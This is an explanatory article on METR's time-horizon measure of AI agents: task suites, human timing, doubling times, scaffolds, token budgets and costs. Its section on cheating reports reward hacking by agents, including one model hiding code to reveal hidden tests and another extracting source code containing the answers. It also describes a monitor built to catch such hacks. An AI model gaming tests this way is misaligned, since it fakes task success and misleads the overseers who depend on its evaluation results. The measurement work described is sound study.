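# Time horizons of autonomous software tasks: how they are measured, how fast they have grown, and what reliability thresholds mean

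## What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete on its own at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of two hours at a 50 percent success rate has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that would take a professional two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published figures for new models since then.

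METR developed the time horizon measure for safety reasons. Many developers of the strongest models have promised to base their safeguards on what those models can do, which requires tracking the models' capabilities accurately. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that set out the method, that existing tests were poorly suited to this.

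### Why test scores could not be compared over years

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. As the research group Epoch AI explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a benchmark can only distinguish between models that score somewhere in the middle. Bad and terrible models both score zero, while very good models and far better ones all score close to 100 percent. Models now pass through the middle range quickly.

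Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at roughly doctoral level, rose from barely above chance to near the maximum in two years. In results collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) got 35 percent and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) got 87 percent. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25 percent. The room left for improvement may be less than 13 points, because benchmarks often contain some faulty questions that no model can be expected to get right.

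Researchers then write a harder test, and scores start again from near the bottom. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that to assess progress over many years, people had to judge how much harder the new tests were than the old ones, and their prior beliefs differed. No common scale covered both GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of 2019, and the coding agents of 2025. Kwa and colleagues also noted that some well-known benchmarks keep the questions that the best models of the day get wrong, which biases comparisons between models and people.

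One statistical fix is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI did this with about 40 benchmarks, estimating one capability number for each of around 200 models, much like a chess rating. The method gives a long-run trend of about 0.6 units a year for frontier models, and it takes little work because it reuses existing scores. But a unit on that scale has no meaning outside it. Epoch AI could explain 0.6 units only as roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

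### Human time as the unit

METR chose a unit that people already understand. The idea predates METR's work. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing advanced AI by the time people would need to match it, and they point to similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Ngo defined a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours for the task. METR turned this idea into a measurement by timing people on actual tasks and having AI systems attempt the same tasks.

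Time horizons might also help explain why, by early 2025, the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, suggested that models struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. The data fitted this fairly well. Models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that took people more than about 4 hours.

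Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, questioned whether time is a good measure of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how. But far fewer people know how to solve the equation, so in some sense it is the harder problem. Rein agreed and said that time horizons leave out this kind of difficulty deliberately. Many benchmarks already rank problems by how few people can solve them, and models do very well on those. Timing only people with the relevant expertise removes most of that kind of difficulty, and what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein called this speculative, and it is probably best to treat a time horizon as a measure of one kind of difficulty, which exams don't capture.

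### One agent and three tasks

METR tests AI agents. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs it in a loop so that it can act, see what happened and act again. METR's reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines an agent's time horizon as how long humans take to complete tasks on which the agent has a given predicted success rate. That rate is the reliability threshold, which is 50 percent for the agent's 50% horizon and 80 percent for its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter because the agent reaches the higher success rate only on easier tasks.

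Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's evaluation that month gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on. Now give it three tasks from METR's collection:

- finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person 9 minutes;
- writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules left to be worked out from examples, which takes 56 minutes;
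- rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor, which takes 8 hours.

A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through GPT-5's two published horizons, gives predicted success rates of about 90 percent for ten-minute tasks, 67 percent for tasks as long as the data-conversion example, and 26 percent for full-day tasks. The 50% horizon, a little over two hours, falls between the last two lengths. An agent with that horizon should therefore still complete some full-day tasks and fail some ten-minute ones. These rates are averages for tasks of a given length. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for a model, so the 67 percent is a poor guide to any particular data-conversion script.

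### Three misreadings

METR's chart of rising time horizons has reached a wide public, but people have not always read it as METR intended. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff complained to MIT Technology Review, in a remark Thompson quotes, of people "reading too much into the graph". According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have taken the chart as proof that general AI is close, and some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart does not measure how close general AI is or whether AI could replace a department.

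A two-hour horizon describes tasks that take a person two hours. Probably the most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work by itself, but an agent could run all night and have a horizon of ten minutes. According to METR, an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it writes code quickly and partly because it takes fewer actions, since it often gets a program right on the first try and has less to look up. METR doesn't report running time because it also depends on the company serving the model and on the scaffold.

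Time horizons can also vary greatly with the type of task. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software tasks but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

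Even within software, the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor or a recent hire. An engineer who knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. A 50 percent chance of success is often too low for handing work over. METR pointed out that where failure has serious consequences and results are hard to check, automation may only be worthwhile at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

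The last misreading is to count many short tasks as one long task. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR says it has done a one-hour task a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few particular sentences can be divided up in the same way. METR wants tasks that are harder to split. Its model case is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. When companies advertise very large amounts of AI work, the volume alone is therefore not evidence of a longer time horizon.

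### Doubling time and yearly growth

Because the unit stays the same from GPT-2 to the newest agents, one can ask how fast horizons grow. METR answers with a doubling time: the time in which the horizon of the best models doubles. If that takes *d* months, a year contains 12/*d* doublings, and the horizon grows over the year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
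|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 12 months |

The claim that horizons grow "threefold a year" comes from the first row, the long-run figure that METR reported in 2025 for models released since 2019. Later measurements show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days (about three months), which is faster than any row of the table. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 100.

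The last column of the table is useful for judging errors. Suppose METR's tasks flatter AI agents so much that their horizons on real work are ten times shorter. With a seven-month doubling time, real work then lags METR's figures by about two years, and with a 3.6-month doubling time by only one. (This assumes that the horizon on real work grows at the same rate, which is a substantial assumption.)

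A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability grows in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### From tasks to a trend line

Estimating a time horizon or a doubling time takes several steps, and each involves choices that can change the result.

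1. METR assembles a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that a program can score. The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 of them, and they ranged from about a second to 30 hours of human work.
2. Skilled people, whom METR calls baseliners, attempt the tasks against the clock. Their successful attempts give each task its human time. Where METR has no usable timing, it relies on an estimate.
3. An agent attempts every task several times, and the program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which the agent passes the scoring without doing what the task asked.
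4. METR fits a success curve to these results, which gives the agent's predicted success rate for any human time.
5. The point where the curve crosses the reliability threshold is the agent's horizon.
6. METR repeats this for other models, plots their horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the best ones. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

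Mistakes in the early steps affect the final result in different ways. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor and the slope hardly changes, which is why Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon. An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because only recent models can do them. The human completion times for most of those tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in the estimates would make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

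## The tasks and how long they take people

METR built its first suite, TH1.0, from three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, already existed. METR wrote the third, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), because the shortest HCAST tasks take a person about a minute and the earliest models could not do even those. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on both HCAST and RE-Bench. The enlarged suite of January 2026, TH1.1, draws on the same three collections.

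| Collection | Tasks in TH1.0 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time per task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | the right answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | reaching the task's target score |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | matching the average score of people who worked about 8 hours |
| Total | 170 | 228 | | |

### What the tasks are like

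A SWAA task is a single small step in a developer's work. In one, the model picks which of four files most likely contains a password (the answer is credentials.txt). In others, it decides which team should look into an alert, completes one word of code or does simple arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues report that METR staff wrote 71 of these tasks without seeing any model's results on them, then dropped those that more than one person had failed. GPT-2 got 40 percent of SWAA right and the first GPT-4 got 98 percent, so SWAA is informative mainly about models from before 2023.

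HCAST supplies most of the suite. Its tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning, and each consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. An agent can solve all of them by typing commands. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is a one-minute task. Writing the data-conversion script described earlier is a typical one-hour task, and making the trading tool run 30 times faster is an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues judge that a ten-minute task can match the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, but that only tasks of around an hour or more could be worthwhile projects by themselves. HCAST's designers wanted realistic work that someone with a few years of experience could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks.

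RE-Bench tasks have no natural finish, because the score can always be improved slightly. In one, the participant gets a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in the wrong order, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. METR therefore gave people eight hours to score as high as they could, and recorded eight hours as the human time for every RE-Bench task. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so this threshold may be a little high.

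SWAA tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than 4 minutes, with few tasks in between. The shortage of tasks between one and four hours mattered more, because the best models' time horizons fell in that range in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of that length. In reply to comments by abstractapplic (2025), who had contributed a task to HCAST, Thomas Kwa said that METR made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because writing good tasks from scratch is very expensive.

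### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the suite that were not in the original paper but later passed quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, changing the human time for 26 of those. METR says the tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

The most important change was the increase in tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error bars for strong models. The upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1.0 to 2.3 times with TH1.1. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in TH1.0, and the other 26 times are estimates. Tasks above 16 hours remain scarce, and METR's November 2026 update added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon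 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Timing people

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. On HCAST tasks, METR bars them from using AI and records their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

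In its advertisement for the job, *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and said it would judge applicants by their work on a sample task. Baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR timed SWAA differently because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application that started timing only after they had read the general instructions.

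For TH1.0, METR used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which is a low rate for skilled people working in their own field. Kwa and colleagues think many of the failures had little to do with difficulty, because some people lacked the particular expertise and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up, because they could expect to earn more on another task.

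Kwa and colleagues also applied the time horizon method to the human baseliners themselves. Their horizon was about an hour and a half, far below the eight hours one might expect given that METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, given the incentives. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore be better or worse than METR's baseliners.

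METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see where the time went. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So a 5-minute task and a 15-minute task may differ less in difficulty than you would expect from their times. This could partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found, in the results of 26 AI systems on TH1.1, that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer.

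### Averaging the times

Baseliners' times for the same task vary a lot, and METR combines them with a geometric mean. If *n* people succeed, in times *t*₁ to *tₙ*, the human time of the task is

(*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *tₙ*)^(1/*n*).

If one person finishes a task in 1 hour, another finishes in 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6, METR ignores the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other two times. That is the square root of 1 × 4, so the task counts as two hours long. The arithmetic mean would be 2.5 hours. METR says that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise its average times by roughly 25 percent.

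In a geometric mean, someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out. This suits the data because baseliners' times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). An arithmetic mean would give a lot of weight to the few people who took very long. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better.

Ignoring the failed attempt made a bigger difference in this example. The third person worked for 6 hours without finishing, so finishing would have taken them longer. Even counting the attempt as 6 hours would make the human time 2.9 hours (the cube root of 1 × 4 × 6), 44 percent longer than METR's figure.

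METR counted only successful attempts for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time on each task would have required far more attempts, and METR didn't want a bored contractor to make a task look hard for AI. But Kwa and colleagues accept that this choice makes the human times too short and so understates the horizons of AI agents. The problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic distrusted the human times for this reason, and added that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. The time of someone who was stopped then but would have finished in ten hours is left out of the data, while a faster person's time is included.

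### Tasks without a measured time

If no baseliner completed a task, or METR never asked one to try, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. Researchers base these estimates on how long similar tasks took and on the informal test runs METR uses to check that a task works and that a person can do it. TH1.0 had 21 tasks with estimated times, all from HCAST.

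METR (2026) compared estimates with later measurements of the same tasks and concluded that 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true human time. A single successful attempt isn't much better, with 80 percent of attempts falling within a factor of about 3. If errors are independent, as METR's model assumes, the geometric mean of four attempts should be within a factor of about 1.7 in 80 percent of cases.

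Random errors of this size don't fully cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too long, just as the top scorers in an exam have on average been a bit lucky. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks. When METR capped every human time at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent. In another test, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60 percent cut.

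Counting only successes makes long tasks look shorter than they are, while noise makes the longest ones look longer, and it isn't clear which of these two known biases is larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she did not take the figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because few of the longest tasks have measured times.

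### Newcomers and maintainers

METR deliberately times people who are new to the code. *Bounty*, a METR call for new tasks, describes the reference person as a decent engineer who knows the programming language and the usual tools but didn't write the code. Most software engineers usually work on code they know well, and METR ran a small experiment to see how much difference this familiarity makes.

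Kwa and colleagues recorded how long maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories took to resolve five recent issues (bugs to fix or changes to make). They then gave some of the same issues to contract baseliners, and maintainers graded the contractors' solutions as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant that the code could be merged as it was, 0.75 that it had only minor flaws, and 0.25 that it needed changes before it could be merged.

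| Work to be done | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Contractor's time as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| Change a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| One half of a two-part issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

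The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers and often had to learn about tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day. Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models of the time on the issues (GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The models did surprisingly badly given how quickly the maintainers finished. Writing the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, for example, yet no model managed it in 30 runs. When difficulty was measured by the contractors' times instead, the models did about as well as their results on METR's other tasks would suggest. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the tools, but they struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

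If these ratios held generally, an agent with a two-hour horizon would match only about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work on a project like this one. Four comparisons in one repository are far too few to establish a general ratio, and maintainers' advantage must vary between codebases. That advantage should also be smaller on METR's task suite, because METR chose tasks that need little background knowledge. Even so, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time on those tasks reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. METR now says its human times are probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

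### Which timing errors change the growth rate

An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the growth rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of 10 minutes and another, released 14 months later, has a horizon of 40 minutes. That is two doublings in 14 months, or one every 7 months. If METR's baseliners were so slow that every human time is twice what it should be, correcting the times would halve the horizons to 5 and 20 minutes, because the agents' successes and failures would stay the same. The increase would still be two doublings in 14 months.

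Such an error also delays a forecast far less than a similar error in the doubling time would. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later.

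An error in the recorded times that grows with task length does change the slope, by an amount that depends on the range of horizons being compared. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew smoothly until the longest tasks took twice as long as recorded, there would be about 14 doublings over the same period, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would become 6.5. This is why METR considers the long-run trend fairly safe.

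Estimates of recent growth are much less reliable, because they cover few doublings and depend on tasks whose times were estimated. Suppose the time horizon of the best models rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings at four months each. If the "eight-hour" tasks actually take people four hours, there were only two doublings, at six months each. METR reports that its own Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

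Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of issues from open-source projects. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners try four issues that were estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 4 minutes that the annotations implied. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took about as long as expected, though six issues is a tiny sample.

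Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so their horizons came out far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over 6 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. This made progress between the two models look faster on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024, and the timing error probably explains at least part of the difference.

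METR's method treats human times as exactly known. One reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did the same because its author lacked the raw data to do otherwise, and the author warned that the resulting error ranges were too narrow. The later *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated human times as uncertain. It accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts at each task, and the guesswork in estimating times for tasks nobody had completed, and it carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

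Individual horizons were fairly uncertain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so an estimate of seven months would stay between 6.3 and 7.7.

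ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to do so. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks, and it may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the human times for those tasks are shorter than they would be if the same people had done every task. The horizons of recent models depend on the harder tasks, so they would be too short compared with those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

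## Running the agents and scoring their work

Like timing people, running the agents and scoring their work involves choices that can lengthen or shorten a model's horizon.

### From a new model to a set of results

METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They measure the horizon on a separate, larger test set, so a tweak that only helps on the development tasks doesn't inflate the result.

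METR then starts six independent runs of every test task. In each run, the agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). The roughly 1,000 runs could finish within a day, but METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

Automatic scoring shows whether the work passed the task's tests but not whether a human reviewer would accept it. METR then checks that the agent had enough tokens and uses language models, keyword searches and its own reading to look for reward hacking. Several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores before METR calculates a horizon. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

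### Does the scaffold hold models back?

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than a basic loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

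In February 2026, METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the time horizons it measured with these scaffolds and those it measured with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sceptics had suspected that the scaffolds understate what models can do, because the two companies have put far more work into their own products. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, with a longer horizon in Claude Code in 50.7 percent of random resamplings of METR's data. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 percent of resamplings.

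Codex had done worse in an earlier test, in which METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. However, the two sets of tasks were not identical.

The intended use of Claude Code and Codex helps explain these results. Both are mainly for people who check in on the work, and nobody checks in during a METR run. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR's connections to both products were also imperfect, and METR thinks better prompting could have helped moderately.

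So METR's scaffolds probably don't lower these models' scores by much, but no scaffold is best for every model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The underlying software can also affect results. When METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house evaluation system, to the open-source system Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Part of this is chance, since only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently in the two systems. A difference of a third between two models' horizons is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

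### How many tokens an agent may use

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have finished with more. To check whether the budget was large enough, METR recalculates the horizon for smaller budgets, counting every run that had not finished within them as a failure. If the horizon stops rising well before the full budget, more tokens would probably not have helped.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt but gained only modestly from those beyond the first 5 million. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be rising at the original limit of 8 million tokens, but it barely changed when METR quadrupled the budget.

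The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result on cybersecurity tasks. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. For example, if horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget, they would double every 2.9 months at the large one.

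AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. In its own data and METR's, the minimum number of tokens any agent used to solve a task grew with human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

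Extra tokens helped much more at AISI because its budgets started lower and its agents had an advantage that many jobs don't offer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that agents could submit answers repeatedly and learned each time whether they had succeeded, so they could use spare tokens for further attempts. The size of AISI's effect may therefore not carry over to METR's tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. METR's checks on models from 2025 were reassuring, but they don't show whether the same budgets are enough for later models.

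### When agents cheat

In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that it had seen increasingly clear cases of AI systems trying to cheat on its tasks. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent succeeded by cheating, which affects some models' scores more than others.

METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to check 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for reward hacking. The monitor had detected 95 percent of a collection of known reward hacks by other models. It flagged 27 of the 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed reward hacking in 14, about 4 percent of the total. Counting those 14 runs as failures cut the 50% horizon by 28 percent and lowered the upper end of its confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

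METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the result depended on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with reward hacking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
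|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | about 2 h 45 min | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | not reported | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | about 3 h 48 min | over 270 hours |

None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is safer but can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the most informative long tasks, and with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

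METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but because METR judged the model's ability partly by the trend, the model can't be much evidence for the trend. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

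Faulty tasks, by contrast, make the measured horizon too short. When METR read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the final model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting reward hacks as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, almost double the published figure. METR looked for faults only where the agent had failed, which biases this correction upwards. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28 percent without the seven tasks, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

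### What the runs cost

An agent that can do a day's work isn't much use to an employer if it costs more than a person doing the same work. METR gives agents generous budgets because it wants to know the best a model can do, so its total spending is a poor guide to what a given horizon has to cost. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to work this out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of how models' horizons grow with the spending allowed per task.

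Ord divided the spending per task by the horizon reached at that spending, which gives a cost per hour of human work. The people on the chart cost at least $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. But each model's last gains in horizon were expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at 2 hours, so the allowed spending per task rose from about $10 to $240. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 fails half the time and cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

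Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that increasingly expensive computation is driving part of METR's trend. If so, agents would be too expensive for practical use when they first reach a given horizon, and real applications would fall further behind the chart over time. He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from o1's prices, which may have made those models look several times too expensive.

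A more basic problem is that dividing the allowed spending by the horizon can overstate an agent's hourly cost. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and spends $1 for every hour a task would take a human, so an eight-hour task costs $8. A cap of $2 per task would turn all its successes on eight-hour tasks into failures, which would lower the fitted curve and shorten the measured horizon. The cap would have to be about $8 for the agent to reach its full two-hour horizon. Ord's method would then divide $8 by two hours and put the cost at $4 an hour, four times what the agent actually spends.

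A reply to Ord made this objection and estimated the cost of individual runs from METR's published data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across recent models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend. The reply also recalculated horizons, counting a success only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human wage. The doubling time for models released since 2024 was still about three months.

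These costs are rough because METR's data give only total tokens, so the reply's estimates rely on an assumed split between tokens the model read and tokens it wrote. Successful runs may also be cheaper than failed ones. Including failures raised the costs of some OpenAI reasoning models but didn't produce an upward trend.

The reply's argument seems stronger than Ord's, at least for METR's tasks. AISI's finding on tokens also fits it. If the tokens needed grow no faster than human time, then at a constant price per token, the cost per hour of human work doesn't rise as tasks get longer. Computation per task has certainly increased, and models could not have reached their present horizons without that increase. But there is little evidence that developers achieved the growth by letting agents become more expensive relative to people. The wage comparison leaves out the cost of finding out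 which runs failed, and an agent working at its 50% horizon fails on about half of them.

### Models without a published horizon

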